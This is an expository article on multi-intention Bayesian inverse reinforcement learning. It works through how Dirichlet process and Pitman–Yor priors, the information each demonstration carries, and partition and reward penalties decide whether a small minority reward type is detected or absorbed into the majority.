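# How Small a Group of Demonstrators Can Be Detected under Dirichlet Process and Pitman–Yor Priors

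## Grouping demonstrations by reward when the number of groups is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The input is usually a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of states and actions, such as a car's position and speed throughout a drive and what the driver did at each moment. The output is a reward function, which scores states and actions so that the observed behaviour makes sense as a way to earn a high score. When the demonstrations come from many people, those people may have different reward functions, and the number of reward functions may be unknown. Bayesian nonparametric models handle this case by sorting the demonstrations into groups and inferring the number of groups along with the rewards. The best known use the Dirichlet process or its generalisation, the Pitman–Yor process. Under either, a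 rare reward type must have a certain number of demonstrations before the inference separates it from the majority, and that number determines whose preferences a system learns.

### From behaviour to a reward function

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a self-driving car merging into heavy traffic to explain why anyone would infer a reward instead of writing one down. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but a good merge also leaves room in front and behind, and balancing these terms by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Recordings of people merging already exist, and they reflect how drivers balance speed and spacing.

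The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function r. Inverse reinforcement learning infers r from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses r to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes expected discounted reward. The optimal action value, Q\*(s, a; r), relates behaviour to r. It is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

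People make mistakes, so a usable model has to leave some probability for actions that are not the best available. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled this by making the probability of an action rise exponentially with its Q\*. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, write the same idea as a softmax:

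P(a | s, r, η) = exp(η Q\*(s, a; r)) / Σ exp(η Q\*(s, a′; r)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the demonstrator in state s. The parameter η (eta) expresses confidence that the demonstrator acts well. Suppose two actions are available, with optimal values of 3 and 2. At η = 0 the demonstrator picks between them by coin flip, at η = 1 the better action has a probability of 73%, and at η = 5 it has 99.3%. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of these terms over its steps. Multiplying them assumes that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout and does not learn on the way.

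Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior distribution over reward functions to give a posterior, the distribution over reward functions after seeing the data. A distribution is appropriate because behaviour rarely singles out one reward. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which three quite different rewards account for the same policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook from 2026, still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. The softmax likelihood does rule out one notorious solution, the reward function that is zero everywhere, because that function makes every action equally probable and so fits purposeful behaviour badly. Other ambiguities remain. For instance, adding the same constant to every reward changes no action probability.

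### Several reward types in one data set

Most early methods assumed that a single reward function explained all the data. Choi and Kim give two reasons to doubt this. Researchers often combine behaviour from several agents because one agent supplies too little, and those agents may want different things. Even one agent may want different things in different situations. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who takes care to arrive safely at the shops one day and rushes to a meeting the next. In education, Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, uses only 53 demonstrations to group students by the reward functions that seem to drive their choices in a tutoring program for probability.

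A demonstrator is a person or agent who produces one or more demonstrations, and a reward type is a reward function that a group of demonstrators shares. A driver who is cautious on Monday and hurried on Tuesday contributes demonstrations of two reward types. Choi and Kim's model allows for this. It assumes that the reward stays fixed within a demonstration, and it uses no information about who produced which demonstration or how many demonstrators there were.

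Two simple ways of dealing with such data fail. Fitting one reward function to all the demonstrations produces what *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) describes as an average that represents nobody. Fitting a separate reward function to each demonstration ignores what similar demonstrations have in common, and a single trajectory may contain too little information to identify a reward function. Grouping pools evidence only among demonstrations that share a reward type. Earlier grouping methods, such as the expectation–maximisation algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, required the analyst to specify the number of groups in advance.

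Nonparametric Bayesian methods can infer the number of groups, but Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say their main drawback is that they need much more computation, especially when states and actions are continuous. The paper's own method first clusters trajectories by similarity of behaviour, then learns the rewards.

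### The Dirichlet process mixture of rewards

Choi and Kim's model is easiest to follow as a story about how the data came into being. For each demonstration:

1. Draw a cluster, either one that earlier demonstrations already occupy or a new one.
2. If the cluster is new, draw its reward function from the base measure.
3. Draw the trajectory from the softmax likelihood, using the reward function of that cluster.

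Each new cluster draws its reward function from the base measure, a prior distribution over reward functions. Choi and Kim describe a reward function by a list of weights, one for each feature of the environment, and their standard base measure gives each weight an independent normal distribution. An analyst who knows something about plausible rewards can choose a base measure that reflects that knowledge.

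The Dirichlet process used in step 1 can be built from an ordinary mixture with K reward types, whose shares of the population follow a Dirichlet distribution, the usual prior for proportions that add up to one. If each type has the same parameter, α/K, and K grows without limit, the result is a Dirichlet process mixture with concentration parameter α. The population model now has infinitely many reward types, called components, but a finite data set can show only finitely many of them. *A review on Bayesian model-based clustering* (Grazian, 2023) therefore distinguishes components from clusters, which are the groups of observations actually present. A rare reward type can exist as a component without having its own cluster in the inferred grouping.

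Inference runs the story backwards. A partition is one complete division of the demonstrations into clusters, and the posterior weighs partitions and reward functions together:

P(partition, rewards | data) ∝ P(partition | α) × Π [P(r_k) × Π P(demonstration | r_k, η)].

The outer product runs over clusters k, the inner one over the demonstrations in cluster k, and P(r_k) is the base measure. Even ten demonstrations can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, so Choi and Kim sample from the posterior instead of evaluating every partition. They alternate between moving demonstrations between clusters and adjusting each cluster's reward function.

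### Two seating rules

The prior over partitions has a simple sequential form, which statisticians call the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each either sits at an occupied table or starts a new one. Customers stand for demonstrations and tables for clusters. If n demonstrations already have seats, the next one

- joins an existing cluster of size n_j with probability n_j / (n + α);
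- opens a new cluster with probability α / (n + α).

Large clusters therefore attract more newcomers, a property called "rich-get-richer". The order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of the final partition. *Why the Rich Get Richer?* (Lee and Sang, 2022) calls this exchangeability, and it lets an algorithm treat any demonstration as though it had arrived last. With three demonstrations and α = 1, all three share a cluster with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The partition that puts the first two together and the third alone has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The partition that puts the first and third together and the second alone has the same probability, because the second opens a cluster with probability 1/2 and the third joins the first with probability 1/3.

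The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter. Teh (2006), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes*, calls the two parameters the discount, written here as σ (sigma), and the strength, θ (theta). The discount lies between 0 and 1, with 1 excluded, and the strength must exceed −σ. When n demonstrations occupy k clusters, the next one

- joins an existing cluster of size n_j with probability (n_j − σ) / (n + θ);
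- opens a new cluster with probability (θ + kσ) / (n + θ).

The Pitman–Yor process subtracts σ from the weight of each existing cluster and adds the total to the weight for starting a new one. When σ = 0, it reduces to the Dirichlet process with α = θ.

Suppose ten demonstrations sit in clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The eleventh then has these prior probabilities:

| Prior | Join the 7 | Join the 2 | Join the 1 | Open a new cluster |
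|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 7/11 (64%) | 2/11 (18%) | 1/11 (9%) | 1/11 (9%) |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.5, θ = 1 | 6.5/11 (59%) | 1.5/11 (14%) | 0.5/11 (5%) | 2.5/11 (23%) |

The discount makes the newcomer two and a half times as likely to start a new cluster. It halves the chance that the newcomer joins the cluster of one, but reduces the chance of joining the cluster of seven by only a fourteenth.

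The likelihood of the eleventh trajectory then multiplies these prior odds. For an existing cluster, the multiplier is the probability of the trajectory under that cluster's reward function. A new cluster has no reward function yet, so its multiplier is the probability of the trajectory averaged over the base measure, which samplers usually approximate with random draws. Suppose the trajectory is equally probable under the rewards of the clusters of seven and one, ten times as probable under the reward of the cluster of two, and twice as probable on average under the base measure. With the Dirichlet process, the weights become 7 × 1, 2 × 10, 1 × 1 and 1 × 2, or 7, 20, 1 and 2. The cluster of two now has a probability of two thirds, although the cluster of seven had the largest prior weight.

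### Priors on the prior's own parameters

The parameters α, or σ and θ, can be fixed in advance or given a prior of their own, called a hyperprior. With a hyperprior, the analyst infers them from the data along with the other unknowns. Teh, for example, uses a uniform distribution for each discount and a Gamma(1, 1) distribution for each strength.

An analyst can choose a hyperprior on α by considering what it implies about the number of clusters. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) starts from a statement an analyst might make about a hundred items, such as "between 3 and 10 clusters with 80 percent probability." It converts the statement into a mean of 6.5 clusters and a variance of about 7.5, then searches for a Gamma distribution on α that reproduces both. A fixed α of 1 implies an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, clusters among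 a hundred demonstrations.

### Three questions about a rare reward type

Detecting a second reward type in a data set is a separate problem from assigning demonstrations to it or learning its reward function. A sampler can find the right number of types and still assign many demonstrations to the wrong one. When Katupilla and Lakshminath simulated demonstrators of three types, their sampler found three clusters, but its assignments scored only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The types behaved too much alike for the sampler to tell many individual trajectories apart.

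Learning a group's reward function requires still more information. Even if every demonstration is correctly assigned, many reward functions remain possible for a small cluster, because a handful of trajectories visits few states and several rewards can explain the same choices. A system that has to act on behalf of the minority needs to learn the minority's reward function, but researchers who only want to know whether they may treat their demonstrators as one population don't need to learn rewards or assign each demonstration to a group.

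### A running example

Suppose a data set has N = 100 demonstrations, of which m come from a rare reward type (the minority) and the other 100 − m come from the most common type (the majority). The prior is a Dirichlet process with α = 1. Two further figures, both assumed for convenience, describe the evidence.

Each minority demonstration carries on average 5 nats of evidence against the majority's reward function. A nat is a unit of evidence on the natural-logarithm scale, so a typical minority demonstration is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under the reward function that produced it as under the majority's.

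Adding a new reward function lowers the log odds of a separate cluster by 6 nats, which divides the odds by e⁶, or about 403. The new cluster's reward function is unknown, so its likelihood is an average over the base measure, and most reward functions in the base measure fit the minority's behaviour poorly. The penalty would be roughly this large if one draw in 400 from the base measure fitted the demonstrations well and the others contributed almost nothing.

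A minority demonstration is absorbed when the posterior places it in the majority's cluster. It then slightly shifts the estimate of the majority's reward, but no reward function in the output corresponds to what its demonstrator wanted. Because the posterior spreads its probability over many partitions, a demonstration can be partly absorbed, for example with a 60% probability of being in the majority's cluster.

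In the smallest case, m = 1, the seating rule gives the prior odds. The other 99 demonstrations share a cluster, so the odds are 99 to 1 that the remaining one joins them. Its trajectory fits its own reward function 148 times better than the majority's, which favours a separate cluster, but not knowing that reward function reduces the support for a separate cluster by a factor of 403. The posterior odds are therefore 99 × 403 / 148, or about 270 to 1, that the demonstration belongs to the majority's cluster.

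## How much one demonstration reveals about its reward type

The running example assumes that an average minority demonstration carries 5 nats of evidence against the majority's reward function. An analyst who knows both reward functions and the environment can calculate that figure. Write P_min(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the minority's reward and P_maj(τ) for its probability under the majority's. The information per demonstration is then

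D = E[log P_min(τ) − log P_maj(τ)],

where the average runs over the trajectories that minority demonstrators produce. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. It is never negative, and it equals zero only if both reward types give every trajectory the same probability. It is also lopsided. A majority demonstration may carry more or less evidence against the minority's reward than D, partly because majority demonstrators spend their time in different states.

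### A sum over visited states

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, of each action given the state, and of each next state given the state and action. Demonstrators in the same environment share everything except the action probabilities, so the other factors cancel in the ratio P_min/P_maj. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and Du, 2025) uses the same fact to group trajectories by policy. The environment's dynamics drop out of its objective, leaving only the log-probabilities of the actions.

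Averaging what is left gives a formula that *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves for any two policies in one environment. Grouped by state, it reads

D = Σ d_T(s) × KL(π_min(· | s) ‖ π_maj(· | s)),

where the sum runs over states s, d_T(s) is the expected number of visits to s in a minority demonstration of T steps, and the KL term compares the two types' action probabilities in that state. A state contributes only if the two types act differently there and minority demonstrators actually reach it.

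By the same formula, D grows roughly in proportion to the demonstration's length, because each further step adds the same expected amount once the demonstrator's movements have settled into a long-run pattern. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) gives the exact version for a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on the current one) that starts in its long-run distribution, which is a term for the initial state plus the number of steps times the average divergence per step. D stops growing if the behaviour stops, for example when a recording continues after the driver has parked.

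### A worked case

Suppose drivers on a busy road meet a gap in the next lane on one step in ten, regardless of what they do. At each gap, they can wait or pull in. Waiting has an optimal value one unit higher than pulling in under the minority's reward, and one unit lower under the majority's. The two types choose in the same way everywhere else.

Under the softmax at η = 1, a minority driver waits at 73% of gaps and a majority driver at 27%. Each wait therefore adds log(0.731/0.269) = 1 nat of evidence for the minority's reward, and each time the driver pulls in, the total drops by 1 nat. A minority driver's total rises by an average of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 nats per gap, or 0.046 nats per step. At that rate, a demonstration reaches 5 nats after about 108 steps.

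| η | Minority driver waits | Nats per gap | D, 108 steps | D, 216 steps | D, 108 steps, gaps ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.12 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 | 16.5 | 32.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.93 | 53.3 | 106.6 | 5.3 |

Doubling the length doubles D, but η has a steeper effect at the low end, where going from 0.5 to 1 nearly quadruples the information. If a gap appears on only one step in a hundred, a demonstration at η = 1 needs more than a thousand steps to carry 5 nats, however plainly the two types disagree on those steps. A strong preference about emergencies may therefore have almost no effect on ordinary driving. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) derives the same weighting by expected visits for small changes to a reward function.

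D is an average, and individual demonstrations vary widely around it. For a drive with exactly eleven gaps, D is 5.1 nats, but about 4.8% of minority drivers will pull into more gaps than they decline, and their demonstrations will then favour the majority's reward. The analyst cannot tell from such a recording that it is unrepresentative.

### Careful drivers, careless drivers and different rewards

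A higher η doesn't always make a demonstration more informative. Suppose both types prefer to wait, the minority by one unit and the majority by two. The information per gap rises from 0.083 nats at η = 1 to 0.130 at η = 2, then falls to 0.027 at η = 5, where nearly everybody waits. Very careful demonstrators make their first choice obvious but reveal little about how strongly they prefer it, so some carelessness helps distinguish reward types that rank the actions in the same order.

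The softmax depends on η and the optimal values only through their product, so a preference of two units at η = 1 produces exactly the same behaviour as a preference of one unit at η = 2. The difference of 0.083 nats could therefore also arise between two groups who want the same thing, one of which acts more consistently than the other. A model with a single fixed η, such as Choi and Kim's, can represent that difference only as a difference in reward.

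Zhu and colleagues built their model to avoid this. It gives each trajectory a reward class and, separately, a temperature, which corresponds to 1/η. They applied it to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks and compared versions by the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. A version with one reward and four temperatures scored almost exactly the same as a version with three rewards and one temperature. The best version had four rewards and three temperatures. So rewards probably did differ across these migrations, but a model in which only reward or only temperature varied could have explained much of the variation.

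### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. The best-known case is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number called its potential. It then adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the state where the step ends, minus the potential of the state where it begins. If a slip road has a potential of 3 and everything else has a potential of 0, a driver gains a little less than 3 points on entering it and loses 3 on leaving. Over a whole discounted future, these adjustments cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. The driver's actions can't affect that amount, so the adjustments don't change the driver's choices.

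A second adjustment moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by a combination of these two adjustments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) stated the result earlier.

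For two such rewards, every trajectory has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so D is zero and no number of demonstrations provides evidence for separating the two groups. Merging them is harmless within that environment, because both groups want the same behaviour. It can do harm if a system uses the learned reward in another environment, where the shaping may no longer cancel.

Behaviour in one environment leaves one free number per state in the reward, but behaviour in a second can determine the reward up to an additive constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics or with different discount factors. It gives a rank condition on the two sets of transition probabilities for when two environments are enough. If the condition holds,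 two rewards that differ by more than a constant must produce different behaviour in at least one of the environments, so D is positive there. The condition fails whenever some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the demonstrator's actions. Weather and stock prices are often modelled this way, and no number of experts is then enough to recover the reward.

### Longer demonstrations or more of them

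More demonstrations help an algorithm learn what each reward type is like, but they do little to show which type produced a particular short demonstration. Zhu and colleagues simulated this on a grid of 80 cells, with two temperatures and two rewards that drew agents towards opposite corners. They scored the assignments of new trajectories from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Training trajectories | Steps in each | Assignment score | Reward error |
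|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Using six times as many ten-step trajectories more than halved the error in the learned rewards but barely changed assignment accuracy. A trajectory counts as correctly assigned only if both its reward and its temperature are right, so the score understates how well the algorithm recovered the reward alone. Still, ten steps were too few for accurate assignment at any sample size in the experiment.

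Zhu and colleagues also prove that if each of K rewards appears with each of H temperatures, the distribution of trajectories of 2KH|S| − 1 steps determines the whole mixture, where |S| is the number of states. For the simulated grid, this length is 639 steps. The length is sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem applies to the exact distribution of trajectories, which an analyst could learn only from unlimited data.

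Miles and Webber (2024), in *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains*, turn the point about length into a limit on any method of assignment. Let μ(i) be the share of trajectories that come from type i, and D(i‖j) the divergence of type i from type j. Even a classifier that knows every type and every share exactly must misassign at least this fraction of trajectories:

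½ Σ_i max_{j≠i} e^(−D(i‖j)) / (1/μ(i) + 1/μ(j)).

For two types with the same divergence in both directions, this simplifies to μ(1 − μ)e^(−D), where μ is the minority's share. The exponential matters most because doubling the demonstration's length doubles D, which squares e^(−D). As a rule of thumb, Miles and Webber say this can reduce an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

The bound is loose at the scale of the running example. If 10 of the 100 drivers belong to the minority and every drive has eleven gaps, the bound implies an error rate of at least 0.06%. The best possible classifier, which assigns a driver to the minority after seven or more waits, errs on 2.5% of drives, about 45 times as many.

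The overall error rate is also a poor measure of how well a classifier detects the minority. That same classifier misses 15% of minority drives, while one that assigned every drive to the majority would miss every minority drive and still have an overall error of only 10%. Ignoring a tiny group produces few errors in total, which is also why the factor μ(1 − μ) shrinks as the minority becomes rarer.

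Miles and Webber tested their algorithm on the listening histories of ten heavy users of the music service Last.fm. They reduced each history to a sequence of genres, cut it into 75 segments, and used the algorithm to sort the segments by user. It misassigned 45% of segments when they were 100 genre changes long and 30% when they were 250 long. If the error had fallen exponentially from 45%, it would have been about 14% at the longer length.

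Most of the remaining mistakes involved four users with similar histories. When several groups are present, the most similar ones account for most of the error. Merging these four users is a mistake if the goal is to tell individuals apart, but they may be of one type, in which case an algorithm that looks for types should merge them. In a separate analysis of 497 users, each with a history of 1,000 genre changes, the largest groups corresponded to indie, electronic and metal, with indie by far the largest.

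### Sorting every demonstration correctly

The standard for D rises if the analyst wants every demonstration in the right group. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, derive a condition that any reasonable algorithm must satisfy, where "reasonable" excludes algorithms that happen to output the right answer for one data set and fail if the group sizes change slightly. Suppose an algorithm is to misassign at most a fraction ε of N trajectories, with a probability of failure no greater than δ. Let α_min be the smallest group's share and D the smallest divergence between any two types over a whole trajectory. Then

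4D ≥ (1/(εN)) log(1/(2δ)) + log(α_min / (16eε)).

If the analyst will accept only a handful of errors no matter how large the data set is, ε must shrink like 1/N and D must grow like log N. A larger data set contains more unrepresentative demonstrations, so each demonstration must carry more evidence to keep the number of errors that small. In the large-sample form of the condition, having ten times as many trajectories means each one needs about 1.15 more nats, or another 25 steps in the driving example.

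The inequality sets only a weak requirement for small data sets. With N = 100, a minority of 10, one permitted error and δ = 0.05, D must be at least 0.21 nats. D is 24 times that for the drives with eleven gaps, yet the best classifier still makes 2.5 errors on average. The result is useful for showing that the required D grows with log N, but its constants are too loose for planning a study.

The inequality limits total errors, so every member of a group smaller than the permitted fraction can be sorted wrongly without breaking the limit. A smaller α_min, the term for the smallest group, lowers the right-hand side, but this doesn't mean that rare types are easier to sort. The logarithm is negative whenever α_min is below about 43 times ε.

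The proof also assumes that the algorithm knows exactly how each type behaves, which Lee and colleagues think makes the bound too weak. In their guarantee for an algorithm that has to learn the types from data, the required trajectory length and total amount of data instead increase as the smallest group shrinks.

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, give a similar guarantee. Their method recovers every label with high probability given on the order of K²S trajectories of length K^(3/2) t_mix, where K is the number of types, S is the number of states, and t_mix is the mixing time, roughly how long a trajectory takes to forget where it began. Among other factors, the number of trajectories also scales with the inverse square of the rarest type's share, so halving that share quadruples the number required overall and doubles the number required from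 the rarest type. Kausik and colleagues call this dependence conservative, and the guarantee gives only a sufficient condition, so a rare type may need fewer.

Their experiment supports the idea that mixing time matters. On an eight-by-eight grid with a mixing time of about 25 steps, the clustering error dropped sharply once trajectories reached 60 to 70 steps.

Mixing also affects how evenly information is spread across trajectories. Lee and colleagues constructed two chains that behave differently in only two of ten states. The other eight states form a maze. They then made the maze slower to cross without changing the long-run divergence per step, which stayed at about 0.005 nats. With the slower maze, the error fell more slowly as trajectories got longer. Presumably, some trajectories spent most of their time in the maze and provided almost no information, while others spent longer in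 the two informative states and provided more than was needed.

### From Markov chains to people in a known environment

Miles and Webber's theorem holds for mixtures in general, so it applies unchanged to softmax demonstrators. The other results concern Markov chains, which have no actions. But a demonstrator with a fixed policy forms a Markov chain if each state-action pair counts as a single state, and the divergence between two such chains is the sum over visited states given above. The Lee bound should therefore carry over too, provided that demonstrators keep moving and can return to every state. Trips that end at a destination don't meet this condition. Lee and colleagues leave the extension to decision processes for future work.

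The guarantee from Kausik and colleagues is harder to apply. It covers decision processes, but it requires at least one state and action for which the next-state probabilities differ between types. Their experiment varied the environment and kept the policy the same. People with different preferences in one shared environment differ in policy but have the same next-state probabilities, so the separation that the theorem relies on is exactly zero. An analyst could discard the actions and keep only the sequence of states, since different choices lead to different movements, but this loses evidence whenever two actions can lead to the same state.

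Requirements on trajectory length may also be too pessimistic for reward learning. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues estimates a separate set of probabilities for every state, and its guarantee requires trajectories whose length grows with the square of the number of states. With a reward function, behaviour in different states depends on the same parameters. In the grid that Zhu and colleagues simulated, four weights determine what an agent does in all 80 cells, so a choice in one corner gives information about behaviour in another.

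Demonstrations that have no states in common are hard to compare without a link between the policy's actions in different states. Hu and colleagues show that when policies are deterministic and unrelated across states, two trajectories conflict only if they take different actions in the same state, and several quite different groupings can then fit the data equally well.

### Several demonstrations from one person

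If the analyst knows that one person produced several demonstrations, and that person's reward stayed the same throughout, the demonstrations' log-likelihood ratios add, because the demonstrations are independent given the reward. Three demonstrations that each provide 5 nats of evidence about the person's reward together provide 15 nats, as much as one demonstration three times as long.

In the driving example, a single drive with eleven gaps favours the wrong type 4.8% of the time. Three such drives from the same person do so only 0.23% of the time. Collecting three drives from three unknown people does not improve the assignment of any one of them nearly as much. When the task is short, recording who produced each demonstration is therefore an easy way to get the benefit of longer recordings.

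The gain from linking a person's demonstrations depends on that person's reward type staying the same. If a driver's type changes from one day to the next, linking the drives forces the model to choose one type or average over both. The storks may change type as they age. Zhu and colleagues treated each bird's migration in each year as a separate trajectory, and found that each additional year of age lowered the probability of belonging to one southwestward-migrating class by 5.5 percentage points. If individual birds do change type, linking all of a bird's migrations would have hidden the change. A model can allow for such changes by giving each person their own mix of reward types. A second demonstration then still provides some information about the first, but less than a full D.

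## What the posterior charges for a separate group

Ten minority demonstrations at 5 nats each provide 50 nats of evidence against the majority's reward function. The posterior favors a separate cluster for them only if that evidence outweighs two penalties. There is a partition penalty because the prior gives any particular split of the data a low probability, and a reward penalty because the new cluster's reward function is not known in advance.

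Franzolini and Rebaudo (2023), in *Entropy regularization in probabilistic clustering*, write the negative log posterior as the sum of a likelihood cost, a partition cost and a base cost, which comes from the base measure. The likelihood cost is usually lowest when each observation has its own cluster, because a parameter fitted to one observation matches it at least as well as a shared parameter does. Without the partition and base costs, each demonstration would therefore usually end up in its own cluster.

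### The prior odds of a particular split

Under a Dirichlet process, a partition of N demonstrations into k clusters of sizes n_1, …, n_k has the probability

P(partition | α) = α^k × (n_1 − 1)! × … × (n_k − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + N − 1)],

a formula that Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, use to study the number of clusters in large samples. Suppose that all N demonstrations share a cluster in one partition, while in another m particular demonstrations have a cluster to themselves. The denominator is the same for both. The numerator is α(N − 1)! for the first and α²(m − 1)!(N − m − 1)! for the second, so the prior odds in favour of the split are

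α (m − 1)! (N − m − 1)! / (N − 1)!.

If the data contain other clusters, their factors also cancel, and N is then the number of demonstrations in the two clusters being compared.

The seating rule gives the same odds one demonstration at a time. If m = 10, α = 1, and the 90 majority demonstrations are seated first, the first minority demonstration opens a new cluster with weight 1 or joins the majority with weight 90. Opening the cluster therefore lowers the log odds of a separate group by log 90, or 4.5 nats. The second joins the new cluster with weight 1 against 91, the third with weight 2 against 92, and the tenth with weight 9 against 99, which lowers the log odds by only 2.4 nats. The ten reductions add up to 32.7 nats.

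### Paying for the names

The negative log of the prior odds is the partition cost. Writing C(N, m) for the number of ways to choose m demonstrations out of N, it becomes

partition cost = log C(N, m) + log(m(N − m) / (Nα)).

The first term is the cost of naming the members. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten demonstrations out of a hundred, and the prior treats them all alike, so picking out one of them costs 30.5 nats. The second term measures how the prior regards a minority of that size when its membership is left open. For N = 100 and α = 1, the costs in nats are:

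| Minority size m | Naming the members | Size of the group | Partition cost | Cost per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 30.5 | 2.2 | 32.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 50.5 | 2.5 |

The prior penalizes small groups only slightly for being small. It assigns a probability of 1% to a single cluster and 5.2% to exactly two. A split into clusters of 90 and 10, summed over all possible memberships, is still one-ninth as probable as a single cluster of 100. Nearly all of the 32.7-nat penalty comes from specifying which ten demonstrations form the smaller cluster.

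The table applies to one exact split, whereas the probability that a second type exists sums over many splits, including those that misplace a demonstration or two. Franzolini and Rebaudo likewise warn that the penalty for a single partition leaves out how many partitions share its cluster sizes, and that this number affects estimates of how many clusters there are. An analyst may therefore detect a second type with confidence while remaining unsure which demonstrations to assign to it.

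The cost per demonstration falls as the group grows because each new member makes the cluster a more likely destination for the next. If m and N grow together so that the minority keeps a share p of the data, the cost per demonstration settles at

log(1/p) + ((1 − p)/p) × log(1/(1 − p)),

which is close to log(1/p) + 1 when p is small. For a 10% minority the simple version gives 3.30 nats and the full formula 3.25, while the table's figure for ten demonstrations in a hundred is 3.27. For a 1% minority the simple version gives 5.6 nats. It doesn't describe a group of one, whose cost is log(N − 1) at α = 1, with no extra nat.

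Adding majority demonstrations makes a minority group harder to detect. The penalty for placing the same ten minority demonstrations in a separate group is 32.7 nats in a data set of 100 and 56.2 nats in a data set of 1,000. If the added data include minority demonstrations in the same proportion as before, the penalty per minority demonstration hardly changes. A project that enlarges its data set by recruiting more people from the majority can therefore merge a minority group into the majority when it would previously have separated the two.

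### Where alpha enters

The concentration parameter α enters the odds as a single factor, however many demonstrations the new cluster contains. Raising α from 1 to 10 therefore lowers the partition penalty by 2.3 nats. This halves the penalty for a single demonstration, from 4.6 nats to 2.3, but reduces it by only 7% for a group of ten, or 0.23 nats per demonstration. The prior odds between absorbing a particular group of ten and separating it would be even only if α were about 156 trillion.

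The factorials account for most of the penalty, and they make unequal clusters more probable than equal ones. Compared with keeping a hundred demonstrations in one cluster, splitting them into two particular halves lowers the log prior probability by 70 nats, while setting one aside lowers it by 4.6. Lee and Sang trace this to two assumptions behind such priors, that the prior multiplies together one factor per cluster and that its probabilities for a data set stay the same when more data are expected. They prove that, for a fixed number of clusters, any prior satisfying both must make unequal sizes more probable than equal ones or, in a limiting case, equally probable.

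The total penalty for separating one demonstration is smaller than for separating a group of ten, but the group provides ten times as much evidence to offset it. A single demonstration provides 5 nats of evidence, and the partition penalty is 4.6 nats, which leaves only 0.4 nats to offset the reward penalty.

### The cost of an unknown reward function

The majority's reward function is already known fairly precisely from its other demonstrations. A new cluster has only its own m demonstrations to learn from, so its likelihood is an average over the base measure:

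∫ P(m demonstrations | r) P(r) dr.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, uses Laplace's method to approximate such an integral by the height of its peak times the peak's width. With one unknown weight and a uniform prior, the result is the likelihood at the best-fitting weight times the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's, which MacKay calls the Occam factor. If the prior spans an interval of length 10 and the demonstrations narrow the weight to an interval of length 0.5, the factor is 1/20, which lowers the new cluster's log marginal likelihood by about 3 nats.

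With Choi and Kim's normal base measure, the peak has a bell-shaped prior beneath it instead of a flat one. *Flatness After All?* (2025) gives the general formula for a normal prior. If the weights have mean 0 and standard deviation s, and each affects a different set of choices, it reduces to

penalty = Σ [½ log(1 + s² m I_j) + r̂_j² / (2s²)],

where the sum runs over the d weights, r̂_j is the fitted value of weight j, and I_j is the Fisher information that one demonstration provides about it. Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls, on average, as the weight moves away from its true value. The first term compares the prior's width with the posterior's, and the second grows as the fitted weight moves away from the centre of the base measure.

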